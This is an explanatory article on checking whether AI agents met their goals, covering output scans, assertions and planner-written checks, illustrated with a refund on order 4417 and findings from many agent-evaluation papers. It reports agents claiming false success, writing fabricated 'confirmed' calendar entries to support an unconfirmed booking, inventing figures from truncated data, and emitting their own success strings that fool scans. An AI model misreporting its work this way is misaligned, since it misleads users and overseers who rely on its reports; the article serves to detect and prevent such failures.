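# Checking whether an AI agent met its goal: output scans, assertions and the planner as judge

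## What is checked when an agent reports that it is done?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function that the model can trigger through its output, such as a database query, a shell command, a payment request or an email. Agents now work through tasks of dozens of steps without anyone following each one, and the model usually ends with a short message saying the job is complete. That message alone is weak evidence that the agent met its goal. An agent may claim completion when the files, databases or devices it acted on show that it did not meet the goal. This failure is common enough to have a name, false success, though its rate varies widely.

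Developers therefore add checks that do not depend on the agent's own report. A program can scan the tools' text output for signs of trouble. Executable tests, or assertions, can query a database or a file system and compare the result with what the goal requires. A language model, often the one that planned the work, can judge whether the work satisfies the request. When the planner does the judging, "planner-as-judge" is a convenient description, though not an established term.

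### The loop and who ends it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that most agents still follow. The model writes a thought, which changes nothing outside its own context. Then it writes an action, which calls a tool, and the tool's output enters the context as an observation before the next thought. For question answering, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or call "finish" with an answer. The model itself decided when it had searched enough to answer.

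Commercial toolkits kept this arrangement. The loop in Anthropic's developer documentation continues until the model produces output with no tool calls. The loop in OpenAI's toolkit ends when the model returns a final output, or with an error when the run exceeds a turn limit. One of Anthropic's examples ends with a text-only turn in which the model reports that it fixed a login bug and that all three tests pass. The tests do pass in this example, but the same report would have ended the run even if they had failed.

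Early attempts to fix this left the checking to the same model. In Reflexion and Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises its own output and tries again. Afoud and Wu (2026) object in *VReAct* that one model still chooses the strategy, picks and formats each action, and judges the result, and that nothing outside the loop can reject its output. Such a loop can also fail by never finishing. In their pilot of 47 runs with one small model, every run without an outside check ended at a step cap or the provider's token limit. That is too little data to estimate a rate, but it shows that an agent can fail to stop as well as stop too early.

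Other designs split the work between a planner, which turns the goal into steps, and an executor, which carries them out. These can be two models, or one model under two prompts. *BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) added a verifier, which compares the result with the user's original instruction and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system plans again. By 2026, some designs no longer let the acting model decide when to stop. In *StructAgent* (2026), a separate auditor must confirm the agent's "DONE". One task required filling in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. The agent claimed completion with 8 cells filled, and the auditor kept the task open until all 21 were there. *StateAct* (2026) starts an independent checker when the agent tries to finish, and can send the agent back up to three times to fix a gap the checker identifies.

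### Claim, evidence and state

Such an auditor or checker should distinguish between the agent's claim, the run record and the environment state. The run record, which many papers call a trajectory, is the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The environment state is what is actually true in the files, databases or devices. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The record may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

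An agent's report can claim more than the record supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to fix missing-table errors in a database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every SQL statement it received, because each one began with a comment, so it never created the tables. The paper also distinguishes unsupported claims from false ones. An agent that writes "the tests pass" without running them may be right, but the record doesn't show whether they pass.

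The evidence can in turn depart from the state, even when the agent reads every reply correctly. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. They write a tool call as an action *a* and a response *r*, with world states *S* before and *S′* after. A tool is "atomic" if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. Tools in real use break this condition in four ways:

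- The connection times out after the server has started or completed the action, so the agent sees an error over a success.
- The action works, but an immediate read returns old data.
- A compound action takes effect only in part, and the reply may still report success.
- Another process changes the data after the agent last read it, and the action fails.

An agent can also write an unverified claim into the state. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent announced a travel booking that it had never confirmed, then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed". Anyone who checked the calendar would have found apparent support for the booking, but the agent had written all of it.

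### A refund on order 4417

Suppose a shop tells its agent to refund 60 dollars on order 4417 and email the customer. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The payment provider accepts the request and returns a record with the right amount and the status "pending". The agent emails the customer that the refund has gone through and reports success. Two days later the customer's bank sends the money back because the card account no longer exists, and the status changes to "failed".

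The case is invented but realistic. *The Refund object*, from the documentation of the large payment company Stripe, lists five possible statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) gives reasons for the wait, including too small a balance in the merchant's account and an original payment that has not yet settled. A bank can return a refund because an account is closed, and according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* that can take up to 30 days.

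The claim here is that the refund went through. The evidence is a reply that looks like success but contains the word "pending". The state is a refund that was queued on the day of the report and failed later. The agent met its goal only if "refund" means submitting a request. A shop that asks for a refund wants the customer to have the money, and on that reading the report was a false success from the moment the agent wrote it.

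A tool-output scan automatically searches returned text, status fields or exit codes for signs of success or failure. For order 4417, it would read the replies from the payment and email tools. A search for words such as "error" or "failed" would find none and pass the run, but a scan that accepts only "succeeded" in the status field would catch the problem. No scan of this record could find the bank's refusal, which came after the record ended.

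An assertion check is an executable test of whether a stated condition holds in the environment state or in an output. Here it would query the payment system to check whether order 4417 has a refund of 60 dollars with the status "succeeded". *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint that also opens with a refund agent, adds conditions that are easy to forget, such as whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent modified only the authorised order. The choice of condition matters because a test that only checks for a refund record on order 4417 passes on the day of the report and still passes after the refund has failed.

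A model judge is a language model that is given the request and some part of the record or the state, then asked whether the agent met the goal. For order 4417, it could compare the email with the payment reply and detect that the money mentioned in the email is still pending. It could also assess whether the email is clear and courteous, which a database query can't do. But it could just as easily accept the agent's confident last message as correct.

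### Why the planner gets the last verdict

Models are used as judges mainly because assertions can't express every goal. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) call much agent work "semi-verifiable" in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, meaning that code can check some requirements but others need judgement. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track a month's spending and update a savings report. A program can check whether the stored savings goal is 20,000 dollars, but a person or model has to read the report to judge whether it attributes the month's overspending to the right purchases. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in its guide. Graders written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid results that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, their verdicts can vary between runs, and they need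 calibration against human graders.

When a model has to judge whether the agent met its goal, the planner is the convenient choice. It already has the goal and any context the user supplied, and it wrote the steps that the agent was supposed to complete. Developers don't have to give this information to a second model, and if the planner rejects the result, it can also plan the repair.

The same familiarity may also bias the planner's judgment. If the planner took "refund" to mean "submit a refund request", the plan contains a submission step, the executor completes it, and the planner concludes that its plan was fulfilled, even if no refund was issued. Crawford and colleagues withheld the plan and the partial results from their verifier to prevent this kind of bias.

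### Right and wrong verdicts

A verifier, whether it is one check or several together, can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts work that does not meet the goal. A false rejection refuses work that does. False success is the agent's error and a false pass is the verifier's, so the report on order 4417 becomes a false pass only if the verifier accepts it. Take 100 finished runs, with invented counts:

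| Verdict | Goal met (70 runs) | Goal not met (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (76 runs) | 66 correct passes | 10 false passes |
| Reject (24 runs) | 4 false rejections | 20 correct rejections |

Precision, the share of the verifier's passes that are correct, is 87 percent (66 of 76). Recall, the share of successful runs that the verifier passes, is 94 percent (66 of 70). Although both figures are fairly high, the verifier also passed a third of the failed runs.

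Precision also needs to be compared with the agent's success rate. A verifier that passed every run would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 70 percent, because the agent succeeds in 70 percent of runs. Some agents report on their own work this way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, examined four agent designs on a benchmark of personal-app tasks and found that two always wrote the status "success" on completion, whatever the outcome. Precision also changes when the same verifier checks a different agent. If the verifier in the table kept the same error rates but checked a weaker agent that met its goal in only 30 runs of 100, it would issue about 28 correct passes and 23 false ones, and its precision would drop to 55 percent.

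Published figures often measure how well a verifier detects failures rather than passes. Sanayei and colleagues tested their verifier on 2,586 criteria, of which roughly 30 percent were unmet. With its strongest model, they report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, meaning that 94 percent of its "unmet" verdicts were correct and it caught 97 percent of the unmet criteria. The same results give a precision of about 99 percent for passes, largely because most criteria were met. These figures are for single criteria, and each run had 26 on average, so the chance of at least one wrong verdict in a run is higher than the error rate per criterion.

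A check sometimes needs a third verdict besides success and failure. Gao uses "unknown" when the available facts establish neither success nor a violation. Of 30 completed test runs, 23 satisfied all their obligations, two violated an obligation, and five stayed unresolved because the requester never sent a reply that the agent needed. A check of the final goal alone counted those five as failures.

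The refund on order 4417 is in a similar position on the day of the report. A pass would be wrong because the customer has no money yet. A rejection would be accurate, but it may lead the agent to request a second refund, and if the first one then clears, the shop pays twice. This is why the checks that Mansoor and colleagues attach to tool calls can return "unknown" as well as true or false. When a check returns "unknown", the software waits and queries the state again. It repeats the action only after a check confirms that the first attempt had no effect.

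## What can a scan of tool output show?

A scan applies fixed rules to whatever the tools returned. Shell commands return an exit code, which by convention is 0 when the command succeeded. Web services return an HTTP status code, where 200 to 299 means success. Many tools also return structured fields, like the "status" field of a refund. In free text, a scan can search for error strings such as "permission denied" or for an expected pattern such as "12 passed".

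A developer might write the following rule for the refund on order 4417. The scan checks the rule's lines in order and stops at the first one that applies.

```
FAIL     HTTP status is outside 200-299
FAIL     reply contains "error", "failed" or "declined"
PASS     reply contains "refund", "4417" and "accepted"
UNKNOWN  anything else
```

Suppose the refund tool returns this:

```
HTTP/1.1 202 Accepted
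{"message": "refund request accepted", "order": 4417,
 "amount": 60.00, "status": "pending"}
```

The run passes because the status code is in range, no error word appears and all three expected words do, even though no money has moved. The word "accepted" refers to the request, but the rule counts it as a sign that the refund was made.

### Accepted but unfinished

The code 202 indicates that the work is unfinished. The http.dev reference page *202 Accepted* describes it as an acknowledgement that the server received the request and intends to process it, though it may never do so. Duby (2015), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the 2014 HTTP specification, under which a server should answer a deletion request with 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but has not happened yet, and with 204 if it has. A rule that accepts every code from 200 to 299 ignores this distinction.

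When a service has accepted a request but not finished it, the scan should treat the reply as "unknown", so that the software waits and queries again. According to the article *202 accepted*, HTTP has no standard way to report the outcome later, so a service may email the user or offer a second address where the client can check the job's progress. Stripe, for example, sends its merchants an event when a refund fails.

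A better rule for order 4417 checks the fields instead of the message. It passes only if the amount is 60 dollars and the status is "succeeded", fails if the status is "failed" or "canceled", and returns "unknown" otherwise. Even "succeeded" can be premature. For payment methods where Stripe must first ask the customer for bank details, Stripe sets this status when it expects the refund to arrive, and changes it back to "requires action" if the bank returns the money.

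### Matches in the wrong text

A scan that searches the whole run record can find its pattern in text that the action did not produce. Suppose the refund tool is a shell script, and the agent adds a success message of its own:

```
$ ./refund.sh 4417 && echo REFUND_OK
order 4417: outside the refund period
```

The shell runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so it never printed REFUND_OK. A search for that string still finds it in the agent's own command. Storing commands and output in separate fields and searching only the output fixes this case, but it doesn't help if the agent runs "echo REFUND_OK" alone, because the output then contains the string.

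A more robust scan looks for a marker that the agent cannot predict and that only the completed action reveals. For example, to check that an agent read a file to the end, a developer can put a random code on the last line. Card refunds already have such a marker, the reference number they receive as they move through the card network. This number can take up to seven business days to reach Stripe. Its presence shows that the refund left Stripe's own queue, but not that the customer has the money. Its absence proves little, since some banking partners don't supply one.

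Documentation causes similar false matches. An agent that opens Stripe's help page to find out how refunds work adds this table row to its run record:

```
Refund is expected to arrive in customer's bank | succeeded
```

A search for "succeeded" now matches before the agent has refunded anything. The same page contains "failed" many times, so a search for error words would reject a successful run. The rule should name the tool, the field and the refund's identifier, so that general text about refunds can't satisfy it.

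### Lost exit codes and missing rows

Exit codes seem safer than words, but a shell can lose them. Agents often join commands into a pipeline, where each command passes its output to the next. Here the second command, tee, saves a copy of the output to a file, and the last line of the example prints the exit code:

```
$ ./refund.sh 4417 | tee refund.log
order 4417: refund not possible
$ echo $?
0
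```

GNU's *Pipelines*, part of the Bash shell manual, explains that a pipeline's exit code is by default that of its last command. The refund script failed but tee succeeded, so the scan reads 0. The usual remedy is the shell option pipefail, which makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails. Weeks's *Add set -o pipefail* proposed the option for the POSIX standard because every command in most scripted pipelines is expected to succeed, and the standard's maintainers accepted the request.

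Pipefail still loses some information. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, three commands return 5, 1 and 0, and the pipeline with pipefail returns 1, the code of the rightmost command that failed. Bash keeps the full list of codes in a variable called PIPESTATUS, which a scan can record instead. The list also helps with false alarms, because the common search command grep returns 1 when it finds no match.

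Truncated output is harder to detect because what remains can look complete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 198 test cases on 15 biology tools. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. They wrote the cases to probe suspected faults, so the count doesn't measure how often tools fail in ordinary use. Their agent generally disclosed problems such as a failed authorisation, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

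If the service reports a total, the remedy is simple:

```
{"total": 10000, "records": [ ...1000 items... ]}
```

A scan can compare the number of records returned with the total given in the reply, and require the agent to fetch any remaining pages. If the reply has no total, the scan needs a separate count or an end-of-data marker. Silent truncation is common. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested public research services by requesting more records per page than they allow. Six of the 14 services that could be tested returned fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error.

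Agents often base answers on such output. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 30 tasks with real files and databases. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3 percent of runs with truncated or otherwise degraded data, compared with 11.1 percent when a command returned a nonzero exit code. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum as the total revenue, giving 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750.

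Kaynar and colleagues also built a scan that starts from the agent's answer. It extracts the main figures and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. For sums and averages, it recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. They chose code instead because, of that version's 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. Together with a stronger model that supervised the agent's steps, the new scan cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of faulted runs. A scan like this can catch an invented number but can't restore missing rows, so recalculating from half the sales table would give 32,000 again.

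### Well-formed replies to a different question

Some faults leave no trace in the reply. Dip and colleagues sent queries with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, with status 200 and no warning. That count was up to 691 times too large, but a scan of the reply would find a valid number in the right field.

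The researchers tested a scan whose rules came from earlier clean replies. These rules included the expected type of each field and the usual relations between values. The scan flagged 3.5 percent of the runs with a wrong count and 6.2 percent of the clean runs, so it was no use for finding wrong counts.

Their own method sends extra queries. For any two conditions A and B, a correct service must satisfy

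N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue has 120 blood samples, of which 30 come from patients over 60. A correct service returns 30 for the older patients and 90 for the rest, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the age filter returns 120 both times, and the sum is 240. The identity can prove that the service did not answer the query as sent, but a fault that preserves the sum will pass.

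Checking the request can be even simpler. If the service publishes a list of its parameters, software can reject any call that uses a name not on the list. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real services with one filter name changed, and this check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.0 percent. The check can't detect a mistyped value under a valid name.

A correct alarm is also of little use if the agent ignores it. Across seven open models in the same paper's main benchmark, agents without a check gave wrong counts in 74.0 percent of faulted runs. Warning agents that the result had failed the check lowered the rate only to 70.1 percent. When the surrounding software withheld the number, the rate fell to 1.7 percent, mostly because the agents then reported that they could not determine the count.

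### Why an error weighs more than a success

A tool can report a failure only if its author anticipated it and wrote code to detect it. If none of that code finds a problem, the tool often reports success by default. An error from the tool itself is therefore usually strong evidence that something went wrong, but how much a reply without errors shows depends on how thoroughly the tool checks its own work.

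Suppose 10 of 100 refund calls fail. Six of the failures return an error, and so does one of the 90 successful calls, because the connection timed out after the refund had gone through. An error then raises the chance that the refund failed from 10 to 86 percent (6 of 7), and a clean reply lowers it to about 4 percent (4 of 93). If only two of the ten failures returned an error, the shop would learn almost nothing from a clean reply, which would lower the chance of failure only from 10 to 8 percent.

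Many tool failures probably produce no error message. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study, argued that bad inputs often produce one but that most failures of the tools themselves are silent. Agents handle silent failures worst. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a single-author preprint, Kraishan (2026) injected four kinds of fault into 24 multi-step tasks with six models. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) returned an explicit error. The fourth changed the content of a reply but kept its form, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials and the altered values in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked.

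A model coded these reactions and agreed with a human coder in 86 percent of the cases both had coded, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap between loud and quiet faults is too large for miscoded reactions to explain, and it stayed the same when Kraishan told two of the models to check every result. This gap limits what a scan for errors can add, because such a scan mostly finds the failures that agents already notice.

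An agent can get an error, correct its call and still meet its goal. Kraishan's tools returned genuine authentication and balance errors even in runs without an injected fault. A scan that fails every run containing an error will therefore reject successful runs. A scan should instead check the last relevant call for each required action and treat a timeout as "unknown".

Even if every tool call returns without an error, the agent may not have finished the task. If the agent refunds order 4471 by mistake, the tool correctly returns "succeeded". If it never sends the customer an email, there is no reply to scan. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, a language model that judges each result on whether the call executed validly, had consistent arguments, respected the constraints and completed the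 task. Tool output alone can at best show whether the call executed validly. The other three checks require a comparison with what the user or the plan asked for.

### When the output is deliberately false

The tools discussed so far have been faulty or incomplete, but in some environments the output may be deliberately misleading. In penetration testing, the authorised search for security weaknesses in a system, the agent relies on the target's replies both to choose its next step and to support its final report, but a defender may plant false replies to divert attackers.

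*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle altered replies by pairing runs of the same task. In one run, the agent received the target's real replies. In the other, software between the agent and the target altered selected replies after the target had processed the request. The weakness remained in place, and the researchers confirmed that the agent could still reach the evidence by at least one other route. Five models from different developers each attempted 15 pairs for each of three kinds of evidence, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 episodes.

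A run counted as a grounded verification only if the agent obtained real evidence and concluded in its report that the weakness existed, and the run record supported that conclusion. Model judges labelled the reports with the source model and condition hidden, and a human security expert audited all 450 sets of labels.

| Evidence needed | Alteration | Grounded with real replies | Grounded with altered replies |
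|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof in one reply | Hidden in every matching reply | 44.0% | 0% |
| The owner of a record | Wrong owner in the first two matching replies | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token that exposes private data | Data removed from the first token only | 84.0% | 58.7% |

When the altered replies hid direct proof, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the paired run, many of them repeats, but made no further progress. They tried a different strategy in 19 of the 75 runs, and none of these recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not change the pattern. A long series of follow-up checks in a run record is therefore not evidence that the agent verified anything.

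Most of the agents' failures came from not finding the evidence, and few came from misreporting it. In the token task, 44 of the 45 runs that found the exposed data ended in a supported report. In the ownership task, 39 runs tried another way to check the relation. Of these, 25 found the evidence, and 22 of those 25 reported it with support.

The agents already had instructions to treat every reply as untrusted, to give error messages little weight until another check confirmed them, and to treat truncated output as incomplete. ATOBench didn't test agents without these instructions, so it can't show whether the instructions helped. It also doesn't show that direct proof is inherently more fragile than the other kinds of evidence, because the software hid the proof every time but altered the owner only twice and the token once. All the runs used the same deliberately insecure web application.

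A scan would have read the same altered replies as the agents did. One alteration replaced a successful login with an "invalid credentials" error, so a rule that trusts errors more than successes would have failed too. If whoever controls the target can rewrite its output, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come through that output.

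## What do assertion checks establish, and who writes them?

An assertion check reads the environment directly instead of relying on the reply to the agent's action. It tests a postcondition, a statement that must be true once the agent has finished, such as "The customer of order 4417 has a settled refund of 60 dollars." "The refund tool returned no error" is not a postcondition, because it describes a reply.

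Reading the state after an action is called read-back, and it works best through a path that the agent did not use. If the agent issues a refund through a tool, the check should query the payment provider with a separate login and code that the agent can't edit. It can then catch a refund tool that reports success by mistake. It also doesn't rely on evidence that the agent wrote itself, like the calendar entries for the trip that it never confirmed. The check can still miss errors in whatever the two paths share. For example, querying the same payment provider repeats any error in the provider's records, which only the customer's bank could correct.

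Reaching the requested state is also different from behaving correctly. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, a single-author preprint, separates three conditions. Let *s* be the final state and *ξ* the run record:

- *φ(s)* is true if the final state is the one the user requested.
- *α(s, ξ)* is true if the task's policy accepts the outcome.
- *ψ(ξ)* is true if nothing unsafe happened along the way.

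A run reaches its goal if *φ* is true, and it is correct if *α* and *ψ* are both true. An assertion about the final state tests only *φ*. Suppose a user wants a record updated only if nobody else has changed it. If someone has, an agent that stops without updating the record is correct even though *φ* is false. Conversely, an agent that refunds the right amount twice and then reverses the second refund may satisfy *φ* but violate *ψ*.

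### Assertions for order 4417

A developer could write the shop's assertions like this, where "before" and "after" are copies of the relevant records taken before the agent started and after it stopped.

```
new_refunds = after.refunds - before.refunds
new_emails  = after.emails  - before.emails

assert len(new_refunds) == 1
assert new_refunds[0].order  == 4417
assert new_refunds[0].amount == 60.00
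assert new_refunds[0].status == "succeeded"
assert len(new_emails) == 1
assert new_emails[0].to == customer_of(4417)
assert other_changes(before, after) == none
```

The first assertion counts every new refund, so it catches a second payment after a timeout as well as an extra refund on order 4471. In a busy shop it would also count refunds that employees made in the meantime, so the developer would have to limit it to refunds from the agent's login. While the refund is pending, the status assertion should return "unknown" instead of failing.

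The email assertions establish that one message went to the right person, but not that the message was true. In this case, the agent told the customer that a pending refund had gone through.

The last assertion is the hardest to write, because a refund legitimately changes other records, such as the order's status and the day's sales total. If the developer forgets one of these, the check rejects correct work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found such a case in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A simulated customer wanted to cancel or change a ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow, so the agent refused and offered to book a new flight instead. The customer agreed.

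The benchmark's written assertions prohibited only cancelling or changing the old reservation, so a new booking would have satisfied them. But the benchmark also compared the whole database with an expected copy, and any new booking would have failed that comparison. The agent received credit only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking.

### Agreement with human verdicts

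In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared state checks with a model judge on desktop tasks. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, including browsers, office programs and image editors. For each application, an AI agent wrote a Python program that reads the application's state through the most reliable channel, which may be the debugging interface for a browser or the saved file for a spreadsheet. Each task has about seven checks on average. The software tries to save the open file before running them, because a check could otherwise read an old version.

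The researchers gave 120 finished runs to human annotators and scored the same runs with state checks and a model judge, using the same checklist. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the model judge on 95. The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where the state checks matched 97.3 percent of the time and the model judge 92.2 percent. In a typical error, an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right in the screenshot but shows up as a mistake in the file.

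This comparison favours state checks partly because they could query the application, while the judge could only read the agent's actions and reasoning and look at selected screenshots. A judge with access to the file might have noticed the spreadsheet error too. The researchers also left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because code couldn't check them, such as diagrams in which an arrow had to connect two particular boxes.

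The state checks needed repair before they reached this accuracy. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks with a model's verdict on each criterion. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong in 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and the checks' agreement with human annotators rose from 85.2 to 94.1 percent. The model judge agreed with the annotators on 79 percent, so the checks were only about six points ahead of it before the repairs. Developers who write assertions for a new application should expect similar errors, and a model judge is useful for finding them even if it doesn't give the final verdict.

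A task counts as complete only if all its assertions pass. The strongest agent in the study, GPT-5.4, passed an average of 88.4 percent of the assertions per task but completed only 68.3 percent of the tasks.

### What a check changes in the agent's report

A check can also supply information that the agent needs for its next step. Suppose the refund request times out. The refund may have gone through (history *h*) or not (history *h′*). Wang writes *Γ(h)* for what the agent can observe after history *h*, and *A(h)* for the actions that are safe at that point. The agent is stuck if

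*Γ(h) = Γ(h′)* and *A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅*.

The first equation means that both histories look the same to the agent, and the second means that no action is safe in both. Retrying pays the customer twice if the refund went through, and not retrying leaves the customer with nothing if it didn't. A more capable model may guess better, but it can't guarantee the right choice because it lacks the information to tell the two histories apart.

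A read-back solves this by showing which of the two histories occurred. The other solution is to make the retry safe. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique key to a request, and the service ignores a repeated request with the same key. The agent can then retry without knowing what happened the first time.

Wang tested such features in pairs of runs that had the same task, model and injected fault and differed only in the tool interface. Interfaces that protected against repeated or outdated actions reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points over 72 pairs.

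In the test of postcondition checks, the tool's reply sometimes reported success when the requested state did not hold, or failure when it did. Access to a postcondition check reduced the agents' incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 pairs. When an action had only partly succeeded but the reply overstated the result, the reduction was 51.9 points, though that figure comes from only 27 pairs.

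The benefit was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the same evidence but already reported so cautiously that it avoided the errors the check would have corrected. Wang tested only a few kinds of wrong reply, so a cautious model may still need checks. Wang also injected the faults deliberately, mostly into simulated services, so the figures don't show how often tools mislead agents in practice.

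### Checks written by the planner

Benchmark designers can write assertions in advance because they know the tasks. A new user request comes with no assertions, but the planner can write them along with the plan, before the executor starts.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system whose planner divides a task into subtasks and specifies the name and format of every value each subtask passes on. The planner also writes "verification functions" for each subtask. Some are Python assertions, for example that a result is a positive integer. Others are plain-language instructions for a model judge, for example that a summary must mention the main claim.

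The executor receives its own subtask and the inputs it needs, but not the user's full request. A subtask passes only if every verification function passes. If one fails, the executor gets the error message and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the subtask still fails, the planner uses the record of the failure to write a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. The system allows up to five such rounds.

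The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the executor and judge. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose judge used only the subtask's instruction as its criterion, without planner-written checks. The table gives percentages for the generic judge first and the planner's checks second.

| Benchmark | Correct answers | False passes | False rejections |
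|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.4 → 40.5 | 71.6 → 23.0 | 0 → 21.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 → 93.9 | 13.5 → 2.1 | 0.7 → 18.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.0 → 93.6 | 12.8 → 6.4 | 1.8 → 0.4 |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 29.0 → 41.2 | 65.4 → 55.4 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 77.6 → 78.2 | 18.8 → 21.2 | 14.2 → 4.8 |

The planner's checks improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, but only slightly on the news questions, where nearly all the checks were instructions to a model judge. In programming, where the planner wrote mainly Python, its checks accepted wrong code far less often than the generic judge did, but rejected correct code much more often.

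One of the competition problems shows how a better check can help. It gives the equation

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

and asks for a value of *x* that is not a solution for any *a*. The executor proposed 2 and −2. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is a correct answer. Substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, which is true for every *a*, so −2 is wrong. The generic judge accepted both values. In VeriMAP, the planner had passed the result of an earlier step to the later one and written a Python check for it. The check caught the error, and the executor corrected its answer.

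Still, a final pass from VeriMAP is weak evidence that an answer to one of the hardest problems is correct. The error rates in the table seem to be shares of all tasks, because the false-pass rate on GSM8K, 6.4 percent, equals the share of wrong answers. If so, the planner's checks accepted about 94 percent of the wrong answers to the competition problems (55.4 of 58.8), and only about 42 percent of the answers they passed were correct, compared with 41 percent of all answers. Retries may be part of the reason. The system tries again when a check rejects an answer, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the checks can't detect.

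A stronger planner doesn't always make the checks worthwhile. With the reasoning model o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4 percent of the competition problems, compared with 58.6 percent for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6 percent of the news questions, compared with 84.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

### Goal-Autopilot and its theorem

VeriMAP's planner can write any check, and nothing guarantees that passing all its checks means the user's goal was met. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a single-author preprint, states exactly what such a guarantee would require.

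In Deng's system, a model converts the goal into a series of steps once, at the start. Each step has a gate, an executable command that must succeed before the system moves on. For a programming task, a gate might run a test file. The plan also contains a one-line definition of "done". All progress is stored in a file, and the system works through it in short sessions called ticks. In each tick it does the following:

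1. It loads the file and finds the current step.
2. A model with no memory of earlier sessions does one unit of work.
3. The system runs the step's gate and records the result.
4. If the gate passed, the system moves to the next step. If it failed, the system tries a fix, up to a set number of attempts, and then records that it could not complete the step.
5. It saves the file.

The system can set its status to "done" only after the gates have passed. The model's statement that it has finished doesn't change the status. A run that can't pass its gates ends in a stall, which shows the user that the work is incomplete.

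Deng's No-False-Success theorem shows that a run that ends in "done" has met its goal if three assumptions hold. Let *G* be the user's goal, *g* the condition that a step's gate should establish, and *check* the command that tests *g*.

- **Gate soundness:** if *check* returns true, then *g* is true. A gate may reject good work, but it must never accept bad work.
- **Floor enforcement:** the system can reach "done" only through steps whose checks actually ran and returned true.
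- **Plan coverage:** if the conditions *g₁, g₂, …, gₙ* on the path to "done" are all true, then *G* is true. In symbols, *(g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ G*.

Suppose a run ends in "done". Every check on its path ran and returned true, by floor enforcement. Every condition *g* on the path is therefore true, by gate soundness. These conditions together imply *G*, by plan coverage, so the run met its goal.

A gate that wrongly rejects good work can therefore stall the run, but it can't cause a false success. This is why Deng accepts strict gates even though they lose some completed work.

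The proof assumes that a condition stays true once its gate has passed, but a later step can undo an earlier one. An agent may pass a gate that runs the tests and then break the code while editing the documentation. The refund on order 4417 could pass a status check and then be returned by the bank two weeks later. Running all the gates again at the end would catch the broken code, but not the returned refund.

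### Where plan coverage fails

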